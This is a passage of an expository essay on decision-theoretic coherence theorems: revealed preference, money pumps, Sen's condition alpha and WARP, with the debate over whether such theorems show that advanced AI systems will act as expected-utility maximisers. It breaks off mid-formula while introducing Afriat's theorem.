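# Coherence theorems and the systems they cover

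## What a coherence theorem is and what counts as a system that chooses

A coherence theorem is a result in decision theory, the study of how agents choose or ought to choose. It links avoiding some kind of self-defeating choice to behaving in a way that fits a utility function, a rule that scores options with numbers. The best-known result called a coherence theorem is the expected-utility theorem, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Economists and philosophers usually call it a "representation theorem", a result showing that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions maximises some function. The term "coherence theorem" is more common in discussions of artificial intelligence, where writers have used these results to argue that a sufficiently capable machine will look like a utility maximiser.

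The theorems assume very little about the internal workings of a chooser, meaning anything that receives a set of options (a menu) and picks from it, such as a shopper, a pigeon, a trading firm or a piece of software. That doesn't by itself show that they hold for every chooser. Which choosers a given theorem covers depends first on what kind of object the theorem is about, and there are at least three candidates.

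### Three ways to write down a chooser

A system's type signature states what goes in and what comes out, without describing how the system works inside. A vending machine, for example, takes in coins and the press of a button and gives out a snack. The signature doesn't specify which snack comes out for which button. *Understanding Selection Theorems* gives the example of the functions "add 1" and "multiply by 2", which have the same signature because both turn a number into a number, although they give different outputs for almost every input. In *Selection Theorems*, the essay which that piece explains, John Wentworth (2021) extends the term to include an agent's internal components and how they relate to the physical system. Inputs and outputs are enough to start with when asking which systems a theorem covers.

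Suppose a chooser, such as a person or an ordering app, picks lunch each day from a canteen that offers at most three dishes: soup, salad and fish.

A choice function has a simple signature: it takes a menu as input and returns the dish picked from it (or dishes, if the rule allows ties). With soup, salad and fish, four menus offer a choice: the three pairs and the full set. A table of four lines therefore describes the lunch-chooser completely. For example, it might take soup whenever soup is on the menu, and salad when the menu is salad and fish. There are 24 ways to fill in such a table without ties, and the signature doesn't favour any of them. Economists often work with a richer kind of menu called a budget set, which contains every bundle of goods that a buyer can afford at given prices. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which proposes using representation theorems to evaluate AI models,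 treats a model's picks from budget sets as a choice function.

A preference relation specifies, for each ordered pair of options, whether the first is at least as preferred as the second. Soup and salad therefore need two comparisons, one in each direction. If soup is at least as preferred as salad but not the reverse, the lunch-chooser strictly prefers soup. If both comparisons hold, it is indifferent. If neither holds, the relation doesn't rank the two dishes. A choice function has no equivalent of this last case, because it must pick something from every menu.

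*Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026), a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, defines a policy as a rule, possibly random, for choosing an agent's next action from its history, which is everything the agent has observed and done up to its latest observation. Suppose the menu is soup and fish on both Monday and Tuesday. The lunch-chooser takes soup on Monday, then takes fish on Tuesday because it had soup the day before. A policy can represent this because the histories on the two days differ, so the actions may differ too. A choice function has only one entry for the menu of soup and fish. Entering both dishes as a tie would record that either may be chosen, but not that the choice alternates.

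So the same system can fit one signature neatly and another awkwardly, and moving between signatures takes assumptions. The usual way to get from choices to preferences is revealed preference, which defines what a system prefers by what it picks, regardless of its internal workings. *Coherence theorems*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, builds on this idea. There, an agent "locally prefers" one pizza topping to another if it takes that slice when offered the two. This definition may be too easy to apply. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace considers a creature that follows only rules such as "given X and Y, choose X" and "given Y and Z, choose Y". These need not imply anything about what it does with Z and X. She finds it unclear when such a rule counts as a preference, and suggests that it depends on something like whether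 the rule tends to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances.

A related worry is that a system needs very little to count as a chooser. DragonGod, a reader who reviewed Wentworth's essay, grants that any physical system can be described as an agent in an environment, but points out that describing a calculator this way doesn't help anyone predict what it will do. Fitting a signature is very easy, and the theorems require more than that.

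### Utility and expected utility

A utility function gives each option a number, and a chooser maximises the function if it always picks an available option with the highest number. For example, if a chooser prefers soup to salad and salad to fish, a utility function could give them scores of 3, 2 and 1. Scores of 300, 20 and 1 would work equally well, because only the order matters when there is no uncertainty.

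Order stops being enough once the options are gambles. Expected utility weights the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. For a lottery L that gives outcome ω with probability L(ω),

EU(L) = Σ L(ω) · u(ω),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an introduction to the subject for people thinking about AI, has a fruit trader for whom an apple is worth 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. Someone offers to take an apple and flip a fair coin: heads pays one orange, tails three plums. The gamble is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, against 1 for keeping the apple.

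That trader hardly needed the formula, since both outcomes of the coin flip are better than an apple. The formula matters when one outcome is worse than the sure thing. Suppose the lunch-chooser can have either salad for certain or a coin flip between soup and fish. If the utilities of soup, salad and fish are 3, 2 and 0, the flip is worth 1.5, so the lunch-chooser picks salad. If the utility of soup is 10 instead, the flip is worth 5 and the lunch-chooser picks the flip, even though the ranking of the dishes is the same. The choice now depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities. The zero point and the unit are still arbitrary, as Levine notes in stating the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, changes no comparison.

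The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* presents expected utility as an account of how people should choose, and notes that classical economics often uses it as an account of how they do. A coherence theorem supports only the weaker claim that the chooser behaves *as if* it were maximising expected utility. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a hospital administrator who funds every measure that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and turns down every measure that costs more than $600,000, with nothing on offer in between. His decisions fit a price of $510,000 per life as well as one of $590,000, though he may have no price in mind and may even find the idea of one repugnant.

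Two conditions on preferences, completeness and transitivity, come up in nearly every theorem. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, at least one is at least as preferred as the other. They are transitive if X ranks at least as high as Z whenever X ranks at least as high as some option Y that itself ranks at least as high as Z. Any preferences that track a numerical score meet both conditions, because "at least as large as" is complete and transitive over the real numbers. Getting from a ranking to *expected* utility takes further conditions on preferences over lotteries, which von Neumann and Morgenstern supplied.

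### Choices that defeat themselves

The standard objection to preferences that no score fits is that they can lead to loss. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023, writing as EJT) calls one strategy dominated by another if it is worse in some respect that the agent cares about and better in none.

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the chooser, that leads to such a result. Yudkowsky imagines a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to get a slice of mushroom and pays a penny to have pineapple instead, then swaps pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom, both for free. The diner ends up with the original mushroom slice and one penny less, so keeping that slice all along would have been better in one respect and worse in none.

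A trader can lose out even without a swindler. Yudkowsky also gives the example of Alice, who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. However she values apples relative to oranges, she would have done better not to trade, provided that she wants apples at all.

That proviso matters because we can't call a strategy dominated without knowing what the chooser cares about, and we can't learn that from a table of picks alone. A diner whose only options are soup, salad and fish has no penny to lose. To money-pump the diner, we have to add options like "soup, and a penny poorer", let the diner choose several times in a row, and assume that the diner would rather keep the penny. Yudkowsky concedes the assumption about money in a footnote, and adds that the penny can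 stand in for the time the diner wasted. That version still assumes that the diner cares about time.

### The four parts of a theorem

A coherence theorem has four parts: a kind of system, a description of its options, a condition on how it chooses, and a conclusion. Wentworth observes that such results typically assume part of an agent's type signature, often without saying so, and derive the rest. On his account, the coherence theorems treat the possible outcomes of bets as a given part of the environment, and the agent interacts with that environment only through the bets. *Understanding Selection Theorems* lists the assumptions for one simplified version. There is a resource that can be measured unambiguously, and the agent has a set of world states. Its actions are bets that may use up some of the resource now and return some depending on the state. It also has a component that selects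 among sets of actions, and only the workings of this component are left open.

The table takes one theorem for each signature.

| Theorem | Kind of system | Options | Condition | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afriat's theorem | Choice function | Bundles of goods within a budget | The picks satisfy an axiom of revealed preference | The picks are consistent with maximising a utility function |
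| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Preference relation | Lotteries with known probabilities | Completeness, transitivity and two conditions on lotteries | The preferences rank lotteries by expected utility |
| Complete class theorem (Abraham Wald) | Policy | Actions that follow observations, with utilities already attached to outcomes | No other policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none | The policy maximises expected utility under some assignment of probabilities |

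Only the complete class theorem has a condition about dominated strategies, and it takes utilities as given. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem yields a utility function, but its statement does not refer to loss of any kind. Much of the dispute over the phrase "coherence theorem" comes from this mismatch.

### Two definitions of "coherence theorem"

Yudkowsky uses "coherence theorem" for a large family of results that share a pattern: we can view a chooser that does not harm itself in sense X as having coherence property Y, where X and Y vary by theorem. Arbital's definition puts this the other way round, so that an agent's beliefs or behaviour must be viewable as consistent in some way "or else penalty Y happens". It also covers theorems without a penalty, in which decisions or beliefs with certain properties map onto some mathematical structure. Arbital's examples include the von Neumann–Morgenstern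 and complete class theorems, as well as Cox's theorem, which concerns degrees of belief rather than choices. This broad usage is still current, and Levine introduces the von Neumann–Morgenstern result as "the classical coherence theorem". Yudkowsky describes his own pizza and apple examples as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, and says that none of them is really a theorem.

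Thornley says a coherence theorem would have to show that any agent whose behaviour does not fit expected utility maximisation is liable to pursue dominated strategies. In the discussion below his essay, he explains that "liable" means there is at least one situation in which the agent would pursue such a strategy, even if that situation never arises. His title reflects his finding that none of the theorems people cite fits this definition. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about domination. Dutch book arguments, which show that an agent with inconsistent degrees of belief will accept bets that guarantee a loss, constrain beliefs but not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern domination, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

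One commenter replied that this is "simply a bad definition". The commenter more loosely defines a coherence theorem as any proof that an agent which follows certain principles will have a certain property. Such a theorem can be useful in both directions, since if the property looks too strong, one of the principles must be rejected. Thornley answered that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem qualifies under the looser definition, but that his objection still applies. He is objecting to an argument about AI that starts from the existence of coherence theorems, adds the premise that sufficiently advanced agents will not pursue dominated strategies, and concludes that such agents will act in line with expected utility maximisation. The first step of that argument needs theorems that meet the strict definition.

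The choice of definition also changes the question of which systems the theorems cover. On Yudkowsky's pattern, a theorem may carry as many background assumptions as its proof requires. A theorem that covers only preference relations, or only complete ones, still counts as a coherence theorem, so the question has a separate answer for each result. Thornley's definition requires a theorem to cover *any* agent that fails to fit expected utility, including agents that fail because their preferences are incomplete. A result that excludes those agents by assumption does not meet it.

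## The argument that a theorem should cover every system that chooses

The case for a theorem that covers every chooser comes from how people use coherence theorems. There is nothing wrong with a theorem that leaves some choosers out, but writers on AI apply these theorems to machines that don't exist yet, whose workings nobody can inspect. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky asks why expected utility should be the best way to decide in every kind of circumstance, and why an artificial intelligence would care that academics like it. An answer that held only for machines of a certain design wouldn't help someone who doesn't know the machine's design.

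The argument for full coverage runs as follows:

1. People use coherence theorems to predict the behaviour of systems whose inner workings they don't know.
2. All they know about such a system is that it faces options and picks among them.
3. A theorem supports a prediction about a system only if we have reason to think that the system meets the theorem's hypotheses.
4. So a theorem whose hypotheses require more than facing options and picking among them does not, on its own, support predictions about these systems.

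Suppose a sealed box chooses the dishes in the canteen. We know only that menus go in and the names of dishes come out. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to the box only if it meets all four conditions. It may well meet them, but the fact that it always names a dish is no reason to think it does.

### The human test

People are capable choosers, so a definition of "agent" that leaves people out can't support a claim about all capable systems. If someone defines an agent as a system with complete and transitive preferences, any theorem that assumes only those two conditions covers every agent. But experiments on human choice suggest that people's preferences have gaps or cycles. If they do, people aren't agents in this sense, and they are counterexamples to the claim that every sufficiently capable system is an agent. To avoid these counterexamples, someone making the argument would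 have to use "agent" in the narrow sense when citing the theorem and in the everyday sense when predicting that capable systems will be agents.

*Contra "Strong Coherence"* makes a similar point about expected utility maximisers and other strongly goal-directed systems. Its author believes that no animal, including humans, has this kind of coherence, and suspects that the focus on such systems set AI safety research back. A commenter on Thornley's essay concluded more cautiously that, to the extent that humans are general intelligences with incomplete preferences, such an agent is at least possible.

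The test refutes a claim about *all* capable systems, but it is much weaker evidence about where systems more capable than people would end up. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* describes a "coherence force" that pushes minds towards coherence, other things being equal, though perhaps so weakly that it often makes no difference. Someone could accept that the theorems don't cover people and still expect this force to bring later systems closer to being covered. That expectation would depend on a claim about incentives and how systems respond to them, which isn't part of the theorems.

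### What it means for a theorem to apply

A coherence theorem has the form "if a system meets these conditions, then this is true of it". Once someone has proved a statement like that, it is never false of anything. "If a whole number is divisible by 4, it is even" is true of 7, because 7 isn't divisible by 4, but it tells us nothing about 7. In this literal sense every coherence theorem already holds for every chooser, and nobody disputes that. People who ask whether a theorem applies to a system usually mean one of these:

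- whether the theorem's question makes sense for the system, so that we can at least ask if it meets the conditions;
- whether the system does meet the conditions, which puts it within the theorem's coverage;
- whether the conclusion rules anything out about the system, which gives the theorem content.

The demand that a theorem "must hold for any chooser" is most plausible when it means only that we can ask whether any chooser meets the theorem's conditions. For example, we can ask whether the diner's circular pizza preferences are transitive, and they are not. We can ask the same of anything that picks from menus, if we read its picks as preferences. For theorems about lotteries, we also have to offer it lotteries or work out what it would choose if we did.

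A system can make choices without being covered by the theorem. The diner faces options and picks among them, but fails the condition. Completeness is the more disputed case. One commenter on Thornley's essay found it a reasonable assumption, and challenged him to describe a concrete and not very dumb situation in which a highly intelligent, powerful and economically useful system lacks it. Another commenter offered three. A system might notice that working out preferences over every possible trade takes too much computation, and accept some gaps. It might learn to imitate human values, including their gaps. Or its developers might train it to detect unfamiliar situations and do nothing in them, so that it keeps the default whatever anyone offers. These hypothetical systems can't show how common such systems would be, but they do show that a system can be useful without having complete preferences,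 and that completeness may have drawbacks.

The same commenter asked for a distinction between theorems about *some* agents with some properties and theorems which prove that the AI systems of the near future will optimise utility functions. An intermediate position is that the theorems strongly hint at this without proving it. The argument for full coverage counts against the claim of proof but not against this weaker claim, which needs its own supporting reasons. The commenter suspected that spelling out those reasons would make the dispute much less heated.

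A separate problem is that a theorem can cover every system and still be uninformative. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) discusses AI researcher Rohin Shah's objection that any behaviour can be rationalised as maximising the expectation of some utility function. The essay broadly supports his objection but treats the issue as more complicated than he does. One way to rationalise any behaviour is to define the utility function over whole histories of the world instead of outcomes such as pizzas. Defenders of the theorems reply that the result is then trivial only because this notion of an outcome is trivial. They say that with more ordinary notions of outcomes and resources, the theorems don't fit every system, and so can be informative about the ones they do fit.

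Solving either of these two problems makes the other worse. Each of the 24 ways to fill in the lunch-chooser's table describes a possible chooser. If a theorem covers all 24, its conclusion is true of all 24, so it can't rule out any of them. More generally, a theorem that fully met the demand in step 4 would assume only that a system picks from menus, so it couldn't rule out any pattern of picks. Supporters of the argument can accept this, since it strengthens their case that we learn little about a system from the bare fact that it chooses. But it also means nobody should expect a better theorem of the same kind to satisfy them. Any theorem that predicts behaviour needs a further assumption, and we then have to ask whether that assumption is justified.

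### The black-box view

One reply is that the theorems don't depend on a system's internal workings. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Thornley's essay, proposed separating how an agent represents its preferences from what it appears to be doing. An agent might have gaps in its internal ranking but remember its earlier choices and keep later ones consistent with them. Steiner argued that such an agent would seem to an observer to value equally any options it had first chosen between without a preference. After enough choices, it would look like an agent with complete preferences.

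A commenter named Lucius generalised this argument. Decision theory, he wrote, treats agents as black boxes that take in information and produce decisions, and whatever happens in between is outside the subject. In his view, all that matters is whether we can consistently describe an agent's behaviour as maximising a utility function. The agent could settle its preferences as it goes along or keep them all in a database from the start.

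If this is right, our ignorance of how a system works doesn't matter, which seems to undermine step 1. It doesn't help with step 2, though, because the system's behaviour still has to meet the theorem's conditions, and knowing that a box picks dishes doesn't tell us whether its picks meet them. We can be just as ignorant of the inside of a box whose picks run in a circle as of one whose picks follow a ranking.

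Thornley leaves open whether decision theory deals only with behaviour, but says that coherence arguments can't. They are supposed to let us predict that an advanced agent which doesn't look like an expected utility maximiser will change its behaviour, because otherwise it risks pursuing a dominated strategy. He imagines an agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares about flavours, it has paid to end up where it began, and we should expect it to stop. If it cares about sequences of trades, it may have got what it wanted, and it has no reason to stop. The trades are the same in both cases, so we can't predict whether the agent will stop until someone specifies what its preferences are about.

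Once someone has named the objects of preference, Thornley adds, an observer can also detect incomplete preferences from the outside, without knowing the agent's algorithm. For example, the agent might never choose anything it likes less than an option it turned down earlier, the policy Thornley recommends against money pumps for completeness. The black-box defender therefore can't name the objects of preference to get a prediction and then dismiss gaps in preference as a hidden internal detail.

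It is a good reply to anyone who wants predictions from behaviour alone. It has less force against someone who says from the start, with good grounds, that the agent cares about flavours and money. Grace, writing for AI Impacts, rejects the black-box view for a different reason. On her account, coherence arguments constrain combinations of outward behaviour and internal features such as preferences, and an observer who rationalises a run of behaviour hasn't thereby shown that it is coherent. If she is right, we need to know something about a system's internal features before we can tell whether the arguments apply to it.

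### The rock

AI Impacts notes that coherence arguments apply only to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart, so some possible entities presumably escape them. Thornley had said that the complete class theorem doesn't apply to agents with incomplete preferences. In the discussion of his essay, a critic replied that one could say the same of a rock, as the extreme case. A rock has no preferences, so nothing it does can be dominated, but nobody would take that as a refutation of coherence theorems. The critic wanted an example of a powerful thing that steers the future, avoids dominated strategies and still can't be seen as Bayesian, which roughly means acting on probabilities and updating them on evidence.

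Thornley replied that the rock lies in the wrong direction, because we can represent it as indifferent between all options, and indifference everywhere counts as complete. The arithmetic is short. Give every outcome the same utility *c*. The probabilities in any lottery L add up to 1, so

EU(L) = Σ L(ω) · c = c,

and every option ties for best. Whatever the rock does then maximises expected utility. The description fits perfectly and has no content, since it would fit any other behaviour equally well.

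His own example is an agent that strictly prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, but has no preference between A and B, or between A− and B. The agent has a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference between two options that remains when one of them is slightly improved. No utility function can represent these preferences. If we treat each lack of preference as a tie, then A and B must have the same utility, and so must A− and B. A and A− would then have the same utility, even though the agent prefers A.

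He also traced where the proof of the complete class theorem would fail for this agent. The proof represents each policy as a list of numbers, one for how well it does in each set of circumstances. It then finds a plane that separates the available policies from any that would dominate the agent's own, and gets the probabilities from the equation of that plane. An agent without complete preferences has no single utility function to supply the numbers, so the proof fails at the first step.

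The critic still wanted an example of something the agent *does*, in a couple of different situations, that is incoherent without being dominated. Another commenter suggested a trader who can't rank an apple against a banana but would swap the apple for a banana plus $10,000. Refusing the swap when the extra is small needn't mean throwing money away, and the commenter compared it to a bid–ask spread, the gap between the prices at which a dealer will buy and sell. A third participant called the rock "a fancy Rorschach test", since whether it is coherent depends on whether we give it no preferences or a constant utility function, and it is undominated either way.

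I think the rock example helps neither side much. Nobody needs a theorem to predict what a rock will do, and by asking for something powerful, the critic has already narrowed the claim from every system that chooses to capable ones. The main disagreement is whether being capable makes a system meet the theorems' conditions. Thornley conceded that people who try to build the most powerful agent they can, without understanding it precisely, could well end up with something close to an expected utility maximiser. He mainly disputed the further claim that a powerful agent that doesn't start out as one will probably become one because of these theorems and money-pump arguments.

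### Conditional theorems are ordinary mathematics

Most theorems cover only some of the cases one might ask about. Pythagoras's theorem covers only right-angled triangles, and people don't consider that a flaw. One of Thornley's critics made a similar point using Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining voters' rankings into a collective ranking can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. The critic said that Thornley's reasoning would also let someone announce that there are no voting impossibility theorems, because their assumptions don't always hold, and that people who work on voting would have good reason to be annoyed.

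A commenter in the thread replied that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to approval voting, in which voters approve as many candidates as they like instead of ranking them. If someone claimed that something deep in the electoral process makes serious defects unavoidable in important elections, it would be fair to check whether the theorem's assumptions hold for the voting system in question. The commenter admitted that the analogy is imperfect, because approval voting is known to work decently and there is no comparable example of a friendly AI.

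Both have a point. A theorem that sorts choosers into those that meet its conditions and those that don't can be useful even if most fall outside. If a person's choices between lotteries don't fit any utility function, they must violate at least one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem's four conditions, and we can find out which. Full coverage can also be too strict a standard. Another commenter pointed out that giving any expected utility maximiser a preferential gap about something trivial puts it outside the theorem but barely changes its behaviour, so the theorem's failure to cover every system may matter little for prediction. Thornley answered that an agent can have any number of gaps, and that one with many may behave quite differently. The claim that the theorem covers almost every system would need its own argument.

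The objection is strongest against step 2, since we usually know more about a system than that it chooses. We can watch a shopper over many weeks, vary the prices and see whether the purchases fit a ranking. With a bacterium swimming in search of food, it's fairly obvious which resource is scarce. A conditional theorem can be useful in cases like these, because we can check its conditions or at least make a reasonable guess about whether they hold. A machine that nobody has built has made no choices for us to observe, so the grounds for thinking it meets the conditions have to come from elsewhere, such as how its developers will train it or how competition will affect it.

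## From a record of choices to a ranking

One theorem assumes little more than a chooser that picks exactly one option from every menu that can be formed from a finite set of options. The chooser's picks maximise a strict ranking, meaning an ordering without ties, if and only if removing options it didn't pick from a menu never changes its pick. Economists call this Sen's condition α (alpha), after Amartya Sen.

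Caliari and Petri (2024), in *Irrational Random Utility Models*, credit the theorem to a 1971 paper by Sen, but the condition is older. Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, finds it in John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining, under the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives", and in Herman Chernoff's work on statistical decisions. It is also one of the axioms in Kenneth Arrow's 1959 paper on choice functions.

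Caliari and Petri take a standard example of a violation from a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. A diner orders chicken when the only other dish is steak, but orders steak when the menu also has frogs' legs, which he dislikes. Since he picks steak from the three dishes, α requires him to pick it when the menu has only chicken and steak, and he doesn't. He may have a good reason, such as taking frogs' legs as a sign of a skilled cook, but α concerns only what he picks.

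### The proof

One direction is easy to prove. If a chooser always picks the highest-ranked option on the menu, removing other options can't put anything above its pick. So it picks the same option from the smaller menu, and α holds.

For the other direction, we start with picks that satisfy α and build the ranking.

1. *Read the ranking off the pairs.* Say that x beats y if the chooser picks x from the menu of x and y. The chooser picks exactly one option from each pair, so for any two options, exactly one beats the other.
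2. *Use the three-option menus to show that the ranking is transitive.* Suppose x beats y and y beats z, and look at the menu of all three. The pick can't be y, because by α the chooser would then pick y over x. It can't be z, because the chooser would then pick z over y. So the pick is x, and by α the chooser also picks x over z.
3. *Check the larger menus.* Whatever the chooser picks from a menu, by α it also picks that option when the only alternative is any one of the others. The pick therefore beats everything else on the menu.
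4. *Turn the ranking into a utility function.* Let the utility of an option be the number of options it beats. If x beats y, then by step 2 it also beats everything that y beats. It beats y as well, so its utility is higher by at least one.

For example, if the lunch-chooser takes soup whenever it can and chooses salad over fish, the utilities of soup, salad and fish are 2, 1 and 0.

Only the last step depends on the set of options being finite. With infinitely many options, a ranking can exist without any utility function to represent it. Border's example is a lexicographic preference over amounts of two goods, in which more of the first good is always better, however small the difference, and the second good only breaks ties. A utility function would need a separate interval of numbers for every possible amount of the first good. Each interval would contain a fraction that no other interval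 contains, but there are more possible amounts than fractions.

Completeness enters at step 1 rather than as a hypothesis of the theorem, because a choice function has to pick something from each pair. Border describes being offered a holiday in Cork or in Ayr and having no feeling that relates the two. A choice function would record a coin toss between Cork and Ayr, or a pick across a preferential gap, the same way as a firm preference. So completeness here is a feature of how we record choices, not something we learned by observing the chooser. Transitivity is different because the signature allows circular picks, and ruling them out takes α and the three-option menus.

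The signature assumes that a choice depends only on which options are on the menu, as lecture slides from Columbia University point out. A shopper who tends to take the first item on the shelf, or who chooses differently when rushed, doesn't have a single entry for each menu. We can't ask whether such a shopper satisfies α until we describe the menus in more detail or average over the differences.

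### How many choosers meet the condition

We can check whether any chooser satisfies α if we have a complete table of their picks. To see how demanding α is, we can start by counting the possible tables. Each table, or choice function, has one pick from every menu, so the number of possible tables is the product of the menu sizes. Three options give three pairs and one menu of three, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 tables. Four options give six pairs, four menus of three and one menu of four, so there are 2⁶ × 3⁴ × 4 = 20,736.

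Each strict ranking produces exactly one choice function, and different rankings produce different ones, so the number of choice functions that satisfy α is the number of ways to order the options. The total for five options comes from *Bounded rationality is rare* (Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson, 2022).

| Options | Menus with a real choice | Possible choice functions | Choice functions that fit a ranking | Share that fit |
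|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 24 | 6 | 1 in 4 |
| 4 | 11 | 20,736 | 24 | 1 in 864 |
| 5 | 26 | 309,586,821,120 | 120 | About 1 in 2.6 billion |

With three options, 18 choice functions fit no ranking. In six of them, the picks from the pairs are circular, like the pizza diner's, so no ranking fits whatever the pick from the full menu. In the other twelve, the picks from the pairs fit a ranking, but the pick from the full menu isn't the option at the top of it. The diner with the frogs' legs is one of these twelve.

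So most possible choosers fall outside the theorem's coverage. But we can't infer from the count how many *actual* choosers fail, because it treats every table as equally likely. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) analyses an experiment with four knitted dresses in which about 70% of participants made choices that fit a ranking on all 11 menus.

A pass is informative because passing by accident is rare. If someone's picks from four dresses fit a ranking exactly, luck is a poor explanation, since random picks would do so only about once in 864 attempts. Giarlotta and colleagues make a similar point about the testability of theories of choice in general, including several that allow people to depart from a ranking in limited ways. The ranking need not be sensible, though. Border imagines someone with a great fear of odd numbers who takes $1,001 over $1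 but takes $2 when all three sums are available. These picks fit the ranking $2, $1,001, $1.

### Choosers that may keep several options

Some choosers narrow a menu down without settling on one option. For example, a diner might tell the waiter that either the soup or the fish would be fine. We can record this with a choice function that gives a set of options for each menu. Condition α then requires that if the chooser keeps an option from a large menu, it also keeps that option from every smaller menu that contains it, but this is no longer enough to guarantee a ranking.

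To see why, suppose the lunch-chooser keeps both dishes from every pair but only soup and salad from the full menu of soup, salad and fish, a pattern that appears in Border's notes. Condition α holds, because the chooser also keeps soup and salad in every pair that includes them. But the choices from pairs imply that all three dishes rank equally, which leaves no reason to reject fish from the full menu.

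Condition β (beta) rules this out. If the chooser keeps two options from a menu, it must keep both or reject both when more options are added to that menu. The lunch-chooser keeps both soup and fish when offered only those two but keeps just one of them from the full menu, so it violates β. A chooser that never keeps more than one option satisfies β automatically, which is why the first theorem didn't require it. A chooser with a preferential gap can also violate β if it keeps both options whenever it has no preference between them.

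Together, α and β amount to the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP). The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the original version in 1938 for consumers' purchases. In Border's version, x is revealed at least as good as y if the chooser keeps x from some menu that also contains y. The axiom then rules out keeping y and rejecting x from any menu that contains both.

The theorem for this case, which goes back to Arrow's 1959 paper, has the same form as the first. Suppose a chooser keeps at least one option from every finite menu. Then its choices satisfy the weak axiom if and only if there is a complete and transitive ranking, with ties allowed, such that it always keeps exactly the top-ranked options on the menu. Border notes that the proof needs only the menus of two and three options. As before, the ranking is complete because the chooser must keep at least one option from each pair.

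Allowing ties doesn't make the condition easier to satisfy. The chooser can now keep any non-empty set of options from a menu, so a pair has three possible entries and a menu of three has seven. Three options therefore allow 3 × 3 × 3 × 7 = 189 tables, but only 13 of them match a ranking with ties. With four options, 75 out of about 26 million tables do.

These numbers apply only if we can see every option the chooser would accept. If we see only one pick at a time, and any pick could be one of several tied options, then a ranking that ties everything fits every record, just as a constant utility function fits whatever a rock does. Border suggests asking people to eliminate the options they haven't chosen, but admits that this works in a laboratory and not for shoppers' purchases or voters' ballots. He also describes having a burrito in the cafeteria on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi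 on Wednesday. We could read this as three dishes tied for first place, or as a single choice of a three-day plan. On the second reading, the record contains no repeated menu and shows almost nothing about his preferences.

### Menus that nobody observes

So far, the record has covered every menu, or at least all those with two or three options, but real records rarely do. De Clippel and Rozen (2021) point out in *Bounded rationality and limited data sets* that ten options give 1,013 menus of two or more, and few people would complete an experiment that offered them all.

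When we don't observe choices from every menu, a chooser's record can satisfy α even though no ranking fits it. Suppose we see the pizza diner choose only from the three pairs. Condition α compares a menu with a smaller menu inside it, and none of these pairs contains another, so the diner can't violate it. But no ranking fits, because the picks run in a circle. If we also offered all three slices, any pick would violate α. If the diner took onion, for instance, α would require onion over mushroom, but the diner has already picked mushroom from that pair. De Clippel and Rozen use a case like this to argue that a limited record fits a theory only if we can extend it to the unobserved menus without violating the theory.

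The right test for a limited record of single picks is the strong axiom of revealed preference, which Hendrik Houthakker introduced in 1950. Suppose we draw an arrow from each pick to every option the chooser passed over for it. The axiom holds if no path of arrows leads back to where it began. In that case, we can build a ranking from the top down by repeatedly taking an option that no remaining arrow points to, ranking it next, and removing it along with its arrows. This ranking gives a pick for every menu we didn't observe, so we can always extend the record.

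When the record leaves out some pairs of options, it no longer guarantees a complete ranking. Suppose we see the lunch-chooser only once, taking soup from the full menu. That choice fits a ranking with salad second, a ranking with fish second, and an incomplete relation that puts soup above both but doesn't rank salad against fish. Border gets a complete ranking from limited records by using a theorem of Edward Szpilrajn, which shows that a transitive but incomplete relation can be extended to a complete one without reversing any strict preference. This proves that a complete ranking fitting the record exists, but the chooser's behaviour doesn't determine how to fill in the gaps. If we assume that the lunch-chooser follows some ranking, we can predict from the record that it will take soup over fish, but we can't predict how it will choose between salad and fish.

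Economists have disagreed about how much this should count against theorems that need every finite menu. Hal Varian wanted to test whether actual purchases fit a preference. By Border's account, such theorems are useless for this because shoppers face budgets set by prices and income, and we observe only finitely many of those budgets. Arrow thought the theory of demand would be simpler if choice functions covered all finite sets, partly because the intuitive case for the weak axiom rests on choices between two things. Sen added that restricting the theory to budgets doesn't remove the gap in the evidence. There are infinitely many budgets too, so an axiom that holds in the ones we observe is still an assumption about the rest.

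Varian's position is stronger when the question is whether a particular record fits a ranking. Sen's point applies once someone uses that fit to predict a new choice, because the prediction assumes the axiom will still hold in an untested situation.

### Afriat's theorem and purchases

Sydney Afriat found a theorem for the kind of record that Varian had in mind. It starts from a finite list of purchases, each with the prices at the time and the bundle of goods that the shopper bought. Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003), in *Two New Proofs of Afriat’s Theorem*, state the condition it uses, which has the name generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Write pᵢ for the prices on occasion i, xᵢ for the bundle bought and pᵢ · xⱼ for what bundle xⱼ would have cost at those prices. If

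pᵢ · xⱼ ≤ pᵢ · xᵢ,

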